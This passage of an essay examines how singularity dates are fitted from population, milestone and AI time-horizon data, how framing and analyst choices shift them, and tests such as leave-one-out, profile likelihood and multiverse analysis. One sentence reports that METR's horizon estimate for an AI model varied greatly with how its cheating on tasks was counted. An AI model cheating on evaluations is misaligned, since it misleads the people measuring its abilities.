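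An analyst who prefers the hyperbola can object that a sum of three exponentials needs six constants, a size and a rate for each mode, while the hyperbola needs only three. A sum of exponentials fitted in 1700 would also have had no industrial mode, so it would have badly underestimated growth over the next three centuries. The hyperbola does predict further acceleration, although Yakovenko's fit to data up to 1700 put the singularity in 3130. Hanson's formula has the advantage that, unlike the hyperbola, it allows the percentage growth rate to stay the same for a long time between changes of era. Neither formula fits the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s.

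Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette kept a single power law and allowed for the unevenness of history by adding oscillations. Their *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001) uses the log-periodic power law that later did so well in the comparison by Jin and colleagues. The correction has the form

1 + C · cos(ω · ln(t₀ − t) + φ)

where C sets the size of the waves, ω their spacing and φ their starting point. Since the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, each wave takes up the same fraction of the remaining time, and the waves crowd together as t₀ approaches. Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and economic output were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

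That is about 25 years later than the date estimated for population in 1960, and close to Roodman's 2047 for output. The three extra constants make it easier to fit booms and plagues, but they also let the singularity date vary more, because a recent slowdown can count as the slow part of a wave instead of as evidence against the law. Johansen and Sornette saw that population growth had peaked around 1970 and interpreted this as a sign that the singularity was being rounded off and the world was already entering a new regime.

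### What a mechanism can add

If the data don't distinguish between the curves, an analyst needs some other reason to choose one. Modis asks for a "species" that can multiply and a limited resource for which its members compete. He also accepts a good fit over a large part of an S-curve as evidence by itself, though this helps only after most of the growth has happened.

Knowing the ceiling independently is especially useful because the analyst can then estimate when the inflection will come long before the bend is visible. If a product can sell to at most 100 million households and has reached one million, it is at 1 percent of its ceiling and 6.6 early doubling times from its inflection. A 20 percent error in the number of households changes the result only slightly. The analyst still has to assume that sales to the remaining households will go as easily as sales to the first ones.

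World population shows that a logistic works much better once the turning point is past. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the population grows, and reaches zero at the ceiling. Current estimates put the 1977 population at about 4.2 billion, instead of Keyfitz's 4 billion. By these estimates, growth averaged about 1.7 percent a year between 1977 and 1997, 1.2 percent between 2000 and 2020, and slightly less than 1 percent from 2020 to 2023. When these rates are plotted against the average population in each period, a line through the first two reaches zero at about 12 billion people, and a line through the last two reaches it at roughly 11 billion. Before the 1960s, the same plot would have given no ceiling, because the growth rate was still rising with population.

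Nobody has an independent estimate of the longest task AI could ultimately complete. Jin and colleagues look for limits in the supply of data and computing power. They forecast that the number of Internet users and the number of transistors on new graphics chips will approach saturation after 2035, but they estimated these limits by fitting more logistic curves. The limit on Internet users is credible without a fit because the population is limited. It is much less clear that AI progress must stop when the number of Internet users stops growing.

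Understanding how a process works may not be enough to predict its course. In the Spanish epidemic, Castro and colleagues knew how the virus spread but couldn't tell from the early data whether there would be a peak. Their model did show that an observer should measure how many people were entering confinement and how many were leaving it. They suggest estimating the number leaving from mobile phone location data, which would provide evidence that isn't in the case counts.

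Kremer's mechanism for population could have been useful in the same way. It produces a hyperbola only while better technology leads to more people, so an analyst who believed it would have watched whether births still rose with income. They stopped doing so in rich countries, where birth rates fell even though people could easily have fed more children. This change was visible decades before world population dropped below the 1960 curve.

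## How framing turns a fitted value into a singularity

A fitted hyperbola becomes infinite at t₀, but the number of people or inventions can't, so something else must happen by then, and the fit doesn't determine what. Analysts have to supply that part, and they have supplied very different things:

| Analysts | Date | What they expect around that date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | late 2026 | Fatal overcrowding, unless people limit births |
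| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | about 2052 | A change to a new regime of growth |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 (not fitted) | Machine intelligence far beyond human intelligence |
| Korotayev, 2018 | 2027 and 2029 | The end of acceleration |

### Doomsday, new regime or slowdown

Von Foerster and colleagues described a catastrophe to argue for lower birth rates. They took the good fit to mean that technology had always kept pace with population, so they agreed with the optimists that people would not starve. They warned that people would instead be "squeezed to death" unless societies cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. Time magazine, covering the article in 1960, introduced von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race", but it also said that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite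 and was using the equation to get attention.

Umpleby lists two batches of letters that Science printed in response, and a 1962 follow-up by the same three authors titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what would follow if a pattern continued, and "forecast" for what they expect to happen. The title of the 1960 article reads like a forecast, although its subtitle is a projection.

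Johansen and Sornette's reading is more cautious, since a change of regime means only that the old growth law will stop applying. Bellina and colleagues also treat a singularity as a possible sign of profound change, but they don't take the infinity literally because it appears only when the analyst treats time as continuous. Suppose that population grows by N²/C a year, with C at 179 billion, and stands at 17.9 billion. If growth is continuous, population becomes infinite ten years later. If it grows in yearly steps, it reaches 110 billion after ten years and 290 trillion after fifteen. Population is then finite on every date and nothing special happens at t₀, but the numbers are still absurd, so the forecast is no more believable.

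Korotayev expects global evolution to slow down after the singularity date, and he rejects Kurzweil's prediction that technology will speed up by many orders of magnitude. He is right that growth must stop following the hyperbola before t₀. But t₀ is only the latest possible date for this change, which can come much earlier. The percentage growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, more than 60 years before the 2026 singularity date. An analyst who reads t₀ as the date of a slowdown needs separate evidence for that timing.

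### The claim that progress peaked in 2018

Press reports that technological progress peaked in 2018 go back to Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020), in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*. They divide the past 40,000 years into four technological eras: hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and the present "scientific-cybernetic" era. Each era has six phases. As with milestone lists, they divide 1 by the length of each phase in years to get a rate of progress. In the expanded version of the article, Grinin and his co-authors give the best fit to the observed phases as

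rate = 1.55 / x^0.9

where x is the number of years left until the singularity. R² is 0.98, and the singularity date is 2018.

The fitted formula becomes infinite in 2018, but the data contain no peak in that year. The highest observed rate is 0.038 transitions a year, in the phase from 1929 to 1955. The rate fell to 0.025 in the next phase, from 1955 to 1995, which is the latest complete one. Korotayev told IQ.HSE, a magazine of HSE University in Moscow, that a singularity "already occurred in 2018" and that we now live in a decelerating world. As evidence, he said that the number of truly important patents had declined since the 1950s and 1960s. If that is right, the peak came half a century before 2018.

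Grinin and his co-authors regard a different date, 2106, as their main result. They found that the phases of each era have roughly the same proportions, with the first phase taking up about 31 percent of the era on average. The first phase of the present era lasted 40 years by their dating, so the whole era should last roughly 130 years. They settled on 135, with new phases beginning in 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080. This gave them four more rates to fit, and the new formula was

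rate = 3.32 / x^0.98

with the same R² of 0.98.

The new date depends heavily on the forecasts the analysts added. The last phase included in the fit runs from 2070 to 2080, so its rate is 0.1. The formula reaches that rate 36 years before the singularity, so counting from 2070 puts the singularity in 2106. The forecasts depend on how the analysts dated the first phase. If they had ended it in 1990 instead of 1995, the same proportions would end the era in 2073 instead of 2090.

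The interview is also hard to reconcile with the added data. Korotayev said he saw no reason to assume that acceleration would be greater in the 2030s than in the 1950s and 1960s. But the forecasts used to estimate the 2106 date put the rate for 2030 to 2055 at 1.6 times the 1955 to 1995 rate, and the rate for the 2070s at four times the 1955 to 1995 rate. He gave the 2106 date a margin of 20 to 30 years.

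In the abstract of their 2020 article, Grinin and colleagues put the singularity in the early 21st century, but in the highlights they give 2106 as a possible date and explain that it marks an "inflection zone" without an exceptionally high rate of progress. A reader could conclude either that the singularity has passed or that it is 80 years away.

### Deciding what counts as arrival

When an analyst has to choose a threshold, a story can affect the date as well as what the date is called. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on such a choice. According to the online essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, he reasons that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 operations per second, and the computing capacity built each year will be a billion times that of all human brains combined.

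Suppose for simplicity that the capacity built each year doubles annually and reaches a billion times humanity's in 2045. It then equals humanity's capacity in 2015 and is a thousand times as large in 2025, a million times in 2035 and a trillion times in 2055. An analyst could call any of these dates the singularity. The choice of threshold matters much less on a hyperbola. For example, the 1960 population curve reaches one person per square metre of the world's land only about 11 hours before t₀.

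The threshold certainly affects Kurzweil's date, but that doesn't show that he chose a billion to get 2045. If a forecaster changed the threshold as new data came in but kept the date, that would be better evidence that the date influenced the threshold.

Some forecasts leave the threshold unclear. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give the example of Schmidhuber's "Omega point", which he expects around 2040. They remark that one has to read his article carefully to work out what would count as an Omega point.

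### Accepting an event afterwards

If the threshold is unclear, someone has to decide later whether the predicted event has happened. Modis, for example, accepted AI as the milestone his own curve had predicted, but counted none of the earlier milestones predicted by the exponential he rejected. This doesn't prove that his forecast influenced his judgement, since many people with no forecast of their own would also call AI a major event. Asking historians who don't know the predicted dates to pick the milestones could help test whether it did.

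Two forecasts can also share a year without predicting the same event. Korotayev noted in 2018 that his fitted date of 2029 was identical to the one Kurzweil had most recently proposed. But Kurzweil's book puts the singularity in 2045, and Armstrong and Sotala quote him as consistently predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. (A computer passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation.) If Korotayev meant this prediction, his fitted date matches Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, not for the singularity.

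In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) link the fitted singularity dates to the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They put the probability of AGI by 2027–2029 "close to one" because these years coincide with the fitted dates. Seven years earlier, Korotayev had interpreted the same dates as signs of a coming slowdown.

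The coincidence doesn't justify such confidence. The lists by Modis and Panov that gave 2029 and 2027 end in the 1990s and contain no AI milestone. Scatter alone gives the 2029 date a standard error of about 17 years. Even a precise fit would show only that milestones were becoming more frequent, not that the next one would be AGI.

### Looking for a familiar answer

An analyst who expects a certain date may keep adjusting a fit until it gives that date, or may publish only the fits that agree with it. Grinin and his co-authors mention that their date of 2018 is close to those of Kurzweil, Modis and Panov, and conclude that their mathematical method is adequate. If analysts judge a method by whether it gives the usual answer, they may discard results that disagree. However, Grinin and his co-authors also published a date far from the usual one, 2106.

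Their expectations did affect that second date in another way. Their theory predicts faster progress after 2030, so they added four points to the data to represent the expected acceleration, which moved the singularity date from 2018 to 2106. Both curves have the same R², so the choice of main result depended on the theory. They disclose all this, and a reader who doubts the theory can remove the added points.

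If analysts often suppressed unexpected results, the published dates would be closer together than expected from their standard errors. Fits to the past events in the milestone lists of Modis, Panov and Grinin give 2029, 2027 and 2018, a span of 11 years. If each date had an independent standard error of 17 years, they would fall this close together by chance about one time in nine. The lists also cover much of the same recent history, which makes agreement more likely. The closeness of the dates is therefore not good evidence of selective publication.

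### Bias in stated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala looked for bias more directly in predictions about AI. They used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They assigned each of these 95 a single median date and tested the popular beliefs that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths and that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away.

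Kevin Kelly, the writer who argued that the singularity is always near, proposed the first belief, which is known as the Maes–Garreau law. If it were true, the predicted dates would cluster around the forecasters' expected dates of death. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the same data, reports that Sotala could check 37 predictions and found only 6 (16 percent) within five years of the expected death. Most were decades away. If the differences had been spread evenly over 60 years, about 17 percent would have fallen in that window by chance.

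*The Maes-Garreau Law*, from the AI Impacts research project on the future of AI, tests the same idea in another way. If forecasters expected AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would predict a wait several decades longer than a 70-year-old would. In the data, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was only −0.017. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for predictions of human-level AI, though something else could be hiding a weak effect. Among those who estimated dates for a singularity, Schmidhuber would be about 77 in 2040, which fits the law, but von Foerster would have been about 115 on his doomsday.

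Armstrong and Sotala found that both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years in the future. They also reported that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares groups of forecasters in these data. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median other AI researcher. Other AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people in neither group, though this comparison is less certain because the samples are small. AI Impacts suggests that people optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it. Since AI and AGI researchers also made most of the published predictions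 (29 of the 41 statements since 2000), AI Impacts infers that the predictions as a whole are probably decades too early.

The gap is evidence that the groups differ, but it doesn't explain why. AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because they know more about it. Since these data can't separate the effects of knowledge and optimism, AI Impacts treats the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias.

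These results all concern stated predictions, so they don't justify adding two decades to a fitted date. AI Impacts applies its argument only to personal judgements, not to explicit procedures that others can check for such bias. A least-squares fit is an explicit procedure, so an optimist and a pessimist who use the same data, formula and error measure will get the same date. Their expectations can still influence those choices, or whether they publish the result, but these studies didn't measure that. We also can't assume that everyone who fits curves wants an early singularity, since Modis used his curves to argue that there won't be one.

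### When a story makes a fit testable

Defenders of interpretation can reply that a date without an explanation can't be tested until it arrives. The mechanism proposed in 1960 required a rising growth rate, so observers could see the law failing decades before 2026. Grinin and his co-authors expect a breakthrough from about 2030, beginning in medicine, because ageing societies will have the need and the money for it. They expect ageing to slow progress after the 2070s, because older people tend to want fewer new things. Observers should be able to check the first prediction against medical research and spending long before 2106.

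A mechanism helps only if someone tests it against data other than the curve it was meant to explain. Bellina and colleagues derive the population hyperbola from the number of possible pairs of people, which grows with the square of the population. Taken literally, this means births per person rise as the population grows. Their equation leaves out deaths, although von Foerster and colleagues had already noted that people were living longer, which also speeds up growth. Birth and death records would help test the mechanism, because a good fit to population totals can't show whether more births or fewer deaths caused the growth.

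For milestones, Bellina and colleagues assume that people make new things by combining existing ones, so each milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by a constant factor. They estimate this factor from the milestone lists themselves (1.67 for Modis's and 1.84 for Panov's), so the model's agreement with those lists is not an independent test. For US patents, they could count the categories of technology available for combination. The number of patents rose exponentially with the number of categories, as expected if inventors combine technologies. But the number of categories grew only linearly until 1980, and patents have grown roughly exponentially since 1900, which gives no singularity date. Even if inventors do combine technologies, progress becomes infinite at a finite date only if their inventions also supply new components fast enough.

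## How to test whether a date depends on the analyst

Anyone with the data behind a singularity date can change one choice, repeat the calculation and see how much the date changes. Several statistical procedures do this systematically. The older ones vary the data or the date within one analysis, while the newer ones, mostly from psychology and social science, vary the analysis.

### Leaving out one point

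The simplest test is to drop each data point in turn, refit the curve to the rest and record the new date. For example, estimates put world population at 0.5 billion in 1650, 1.13 billion in 1850, 2.5 billion in 1950, 3.0 billion in 1960, 6.0 billion in 2000 and 7.79 billion in 2020. A hyperbola with k = 1, fitted by least squares to the logarithms of all six estimates, becomes infinite in 2046.

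| Year left out | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| 1650 | 2049 |
| 1850 | 2047 |
| 1950 | 2046 |
| 1960 | 2046 |
| 2000 | 2048 |
| 2020 | 2033 |

Dropping any of the first five figures moves the date by at most three years, while dropping the last one moves it by 13. An analyst can also drop a whole series. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, this test showed that a date supposedly based on five measures of AI came from only one of them.

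The test can miss points that influence the date together. Leaving out the year 2000 seems to make little difference, but if 2020 is already left out, leaving out 2000 as well makes the date another eight years earlier, about 2025. The test also can't reveal a wrong formula or an error common to all the estimates, because every refit contains the same mistake.

### Forecasting from earlier cut-off dates

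Removing the latest points one at a time and recalculating the date produces a series of hindcasts. With the same six figures, an analyst gets 2025 by stopping at 1960, 2033 by stopping at 2000, and 2046 by stopping at 2020. The dates get later because recent growth was slower than this hyperbola predicts. If population had followed the hyperbola, they would scatter around one value.

Early hindcasts can fail even when the formula is right. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) showed this in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*. They modelled stock market bubbles with the log-periodic power law that Johansen and Sornette had fitted to population. A bubble's singularity date is the "critical time" when the price should stop accelerating and may crash. They generated an artificial price record with small random errors and set its critical time at 9 February 1975.

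When the data ended 192 or 161 days before that date, their method couldn't find it, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. Fits to the longest windows began to agree on the right date when the data ended 131 and then 100 days before it, and fits to shorter windows did so at 70 and 39 days. A hindcast is therefore only weak evidence about a formula if it misses from far away or succeeds from close by.

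A hindcast also needs a reliable later measurement, because the size of the forecast's error can depend on how that measurement is analysed. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a new AI model, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A year of growth at that rate would give a horizon of slightly more than three hours. In early 2026 METR's usual method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast, but the lowest of METR's alternative analyses gave 5.3 hours, about 1.7 times the forecast. Both results suggest that growth was faster than the old trend, though METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime.

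The analyst usually knows what happened after the cut-off. An analyst who tries ten formulas and keeps the one with the best hindcasts has in effect fitted that formula to the later data as well.

### Fixing the date and refitting everything else

A standard error summarises the uncertainty in a date with one number, which can mislead if the fit worsens slowly on one side of the best date or if two separate dates fit almost equally well. The profile likelihood shows the whole pattern. The analyst fixes the singularity date at a candidate value, refits all the other constants, records the sum of squared errors S, and repeats this for every candidate date. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the likelihood of each date relative to the best one is

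R = (S_min / S)^(n/2)

where S_min is the smallest sum and n is the number of data points. Filimonov and colleagues keep every date for which R is above 5 percent, a cut-off they base on a suggestion by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

For example, Korotayev's fit to Modis's milestones, which uses 26 points, has an R² of 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, 0.9988 for 2060 and 0.9984 for 2100. Since S is proportional to 1 − R², the relative likelihood of 2060 is (0.0011/0.0012)^13, or about 0.3, and that of 2100 is about 0.01. These likelihoods are rough because R² is rounded, but the rounding can't move 2060 below the cut-off or 2100 above it. A difference of 0.0005 in R² is therefore enough to reject 2100 if the errors are independent. They aren't quite independent, because a mistake in the date of one milestone lengthens one interval and shortens the next.

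Filimonov and colleagues found two competing dates for the Shanghai stock market, whose main index rose by about 150 percent in a year and peaked on 12 June 2015. They fitted the 180 days up to that peak and got a best critical time of 8 July. But 18 June fitted almost as well, with a sum of squared errors only about 1 percent larger and a relative likelihood of 0.64. Reporting only the best fit would have left out the second date.

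They then corrected a known weakness of the method. An ordinary profile treats the refitted constants as exactly known, so it overstates how precisely the data determine the date. The modified version allows for uncertainty in those constants. It reversed the order of the two dates, making 18 June the most likely and giving 8 July a relative likelihood of 0.91. The index had already peaked, and by 8 July it had fallen 32 percent. The modified method moved the preferred date closer to the true peak, but the two likelihoods are too similar for this to count as a successful forecast.

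The fitting window mattered more than the correction. Windows of up to 160 days gave a critical time near the date of the analysis. Windows of 180 to 350 days mostly gave one 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days later, and longer windows gave no stable date. In the artificial record, the dates from different windows converged as the critical time approached. Filimonov and colleagues think real prices behave differently because the formula only approximates whatever drives them. A profile from a single window can't reveal this problem, since it uses the same formula for every candidate date.

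The limits of the search can also produce a false result. For windows longer than 550 days, the best date lay beyond the 150 days that Filimonov and colleagues searched. The program then treated the last day of the search as the best date and drew an interval around it that they describe as completely misleading. Pedersen's combined fit to five AI series had the same problem. Pedersen also calculated a 95 percent interval from a profile likelihood, but four of the series favour no finite date, so that interval can describe only the scatter in the fifth, the count of papers.

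### Scoring rival curves on data they haven't seen

A formula with more constants nearly always fits past data better. To find out whether it also predicts better, an analyst can set some of the data aside, fit each curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the data left out. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into several groups and repeats this test, leaving out each group in turn.

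When the predictions are probabilities, the scoring method should reward honest ones. The Brier score does this, because forecasters can't expect to improve their score by giving a probability they don't believe. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI model succeeds and 0 if it fails. A prediction of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, and a lower total is better.

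Nguyen and Fithian used scores of this kind to compare ways of estimating time horizons. METR had already fitted a separate flexible curve to each AI model, and those curves predicted no better than a simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single flexible curve for all the AI models, which did predict better than the formula, probably because it used more data. However, they set aside tasks rather than release dates, so their scores help to choose a horizon for each AI model but not a curve for growth over time.

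An analyst choosing between growth curves has to leave the latest points out of the fit and test the curves on them. Which curve predicts better can depend on how far those points are beyond the fitted data. Suppose von Foerster and colleagues had compared their hyperbola with an exponential that had the same population and growth rate in 1958. The hyperbola is closer to the true population in 1990, at 5 percent too low, while the exponential is 19 percent too low. By 2020 the exponential is 15 percent too low, but the hyperbola gives 3.4 times the true population.

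Ge and colleagues had data on only 15 leading AI models, too few to set many aside for testing, so they judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They call this a key limitation and recommend checking which curves forecast best as new data arrive.

### Running every reasonable analysis

None of these tests varies several analyst choices at once. In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a method that does, called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination and reports all the results.

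They tried it on a published psychology experiment about whether women's religiosity changes over the menstrual cycle, and whether it changes differently for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had questioned 275 women and found a difference with a p-value of 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

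Steegen et al. identified five choices. There were five ways to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, two ways to estimate when the next period would begin, three ways to decide who was single, three options for excluding women by cycle length, and two for excluding those unsure of their dates. They took the options from earlier papers by the same researchers where they could. The options make 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. In a second experiment with 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations did.

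A multiverse also shows which choices affect the result most. In the second experiment, the results depended heavily on how the researcher classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could describe either a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the 120 combinations in the first experiment to 40. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse and recommend doing it through better measurement or better theory.

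Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a similar method in *Specification curve analysis*. They also run all the justified analyses, but they plot the results together to show which decisions matter, and then test them jointly. According to HBS-RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide to the method, the joint test can use the median result or the share of analyses with a significant effect in the predicted direction. It checks whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson tried the method on three published findings about discrimination based on names and about the naming of hurricanes, and found that one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

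For milestone series, an analyst could simulate many lists with no real acceleration, in which events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale only because people remember recent events better than older ones. The analyst could then fit both the simulated lists and the real list using every combination of formula, fitting window and error measure. If the real list gave much the same range of dates as the simulated ones, those dates would be no evidence of real acceleration.

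### Six dates from one time horizon

A small multiverse analysis for AI needs only a starting point, a growth rate and a threshold. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, it would take 3.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, and 7.0 to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work. The table uses the doubling times from METR's three fitting windows and starts from the middle of March 2026.

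| Fitting window | Doubling time (days) | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | January 2027 (300 days) | November 2027 (617 days) |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | June 2027 (443 days) | September 2028 (911 days) |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | January 2028 (665 days) | December 2029 (1,369 days) |

These threshold-crossing dates depend slightly more on the fitting window than on the threshold. Going from the shortest doubling time to the longest multiplies the wait by 2.2, and going from the lower threshold to the higher one multiplies it by 2.1. METR's 95 percent interval for the middle doubling time is only half as wide as the gap between the shortest and longest.

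The starting horizon is a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier, or three to six and a half months. The doubling times also predate METR's March 2026 correction. If that correction lowered the newest AI model's horizon by 20 percent, the largest reduction METR reported, and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time would be about 5 percent longer. In the middle row, that would delay the first date by three weeks and the second by six or seven.

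The required success rate matters about as much as the threshold, but the table doesn't vary it. All six dates are based on a 50 percent chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon was 3.3 doublings below the 50 percent horizon. If the gap is similar for Claude Mythos Preview and both horizons grow at the same rate, requiring 80 percent success moves the last date in the table from December 2029 to the autumn of 2031.

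The table also assumes exponential growth. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, as in one version of the AI 2027 model, the middle date for 2,000 hours would move earlier, from September 2028 to January 2028. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon would pass 167 hours but never reach 2,000. If some analyses in the multiverse give "never" as their result, the results have no average, but they still have a median.

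### When some analyses are better than others

Critics object that a multiverse gives bad analyses the same weight as good ones. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman take this objection seriously in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, although Gelman helped introduce the method in 2016. They cite a set of political science analyses that reported widely varying results. Katrin Auspurg re-examined the set and found that much of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once the research question was clear.

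When a study reports many analyses, readers may also take the most frequent result for the most likely one, which a survey of such studies called an "illusion of probability". Three of the six dates in the AI table fall before 2028, but that doesn't mean a date before 2028 has a 50 percent probability. Adding a threshold of 40 hours would produce three more dates, all before 2028, and raise the share to two thirds without any new evidence.

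Part of the solution is to separate different questions. As Rohrer and colleagues explain, *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) distinguishes between options that are equivalent, not equivalent, and of uncertain equivalence. The two thresholds are not equivalent, so anyone who wants to know when AI could do a month of work needs only the first column, where the dates span one year instead of three.

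Steegen et al. accept that someone has to judge which options are reasonable. They want to include every plausible option, even those that seem worse than others, but see no point in varying a choice when one option is clearly best. They argue that reporting a single result is much more misleading than reporting them all, because it hides the judgement altogether. When all the results are reported, a reader who rejects an option can look at the results that don't use it.

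Such an argument could arise over the slowest doubling time in the AI table. A critic could exclude it because a similar rate, applied in 2025, gave a forecast that proved too low a year later. That would leave four dates, from January 2027 to September 2028. A defender could reply that the fast growth since 2024 may be temporary, and that a long window averages over such bursts. The multiverse can't settle this, but it shows that the disagreement amounts to about seven months for the lower threshold and 15 months for the higher one.

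Analysts can also disagree about which options to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe how Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three surveys of teenagers and found only a small association between digital technology and well-being. Twenge and colleagues made different choices with the same surveys and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Rohrer and colleagues conclude that a multiverse is useful for questioning a result, but warn against relying on it too heavily to find the right answer.

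### Giving many teams the same data

One analyst may not think of all the options that others would use. In a many-analyst study, such as the finance experiment with 164 teams, the organisers give separate teams the same data and question and compare the results.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams used the same international survey data, but their results varied considerably. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research reforms, notes that the teams had good reasons to be accurate and that expertise in methods did not remove the disagreement. It also describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain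 scans, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration study had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two measures of immigration, or four counting alternative sources, and six measures of support for policies in areas such as jobs, healthcare and pensions. A team could therefore choose among at least 12 pairs of measures before considering a statistical model. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test.

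Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the results. The spread among the teams shows how much a published finding may depend on who did the work, but it overstates the uncertainty about any one precisely defined question. The same issue came up with a many-analyst study that Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018. According to Rohrer and colleagues, the results varied much less when a later reanalysis kept only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

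The organisers of a many-analyst study of singularity dates would therefore have to specify exactly which date they wanted. If they asked only when a series would reach a singularity, one team might give the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite and another the inflection date of a logistic curve. Even a precise question would leave room for disagreement. Panov and Korotayev both looked for the date at which the same list of milestones would reach infinity, but Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027.

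Such a study can still miss the effect of choices that all the teams share. If every team took its early population estimates from the same reference work, their results would agree more closely than the evidence justifies.

### Deciding before the data arrive

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their analysis plan before they collect or see the data. They then can't choose an error measure or discard a point because of its effect on the result. Preregistration is hard for world population or historical milestones, because analysts already know roughly what the data look like. It suits AI better, because developers keep releasing models that nobody has tested yet.

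METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied at least 24-fold depending on how METR treated cheating. METR's standard rule was already to count cheating as failure. Without a rule set in advance, an analyst could have picked whichever value best matched an expected trend.

The rule doesn't make the resulting horizon correct. Steegen et al. make the same point about preregistration. It prevents researchers from choosing an option because of its result, but the option they choose beforehand may be just as arbitrary, and readers still don't see what results the other options would have given. METR avoided this problem by publishing all three values.

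An analyst can combine the two methods by preregistering a multiverse analysis. For an AI forecast, the analyst would list the fitting windows, curves, success rates and thresholds in advance, and specify which combinations answer the same question. For a forecast of the next historical milestone, the analyst would also have to name the people who will decide whether an event counts as one.
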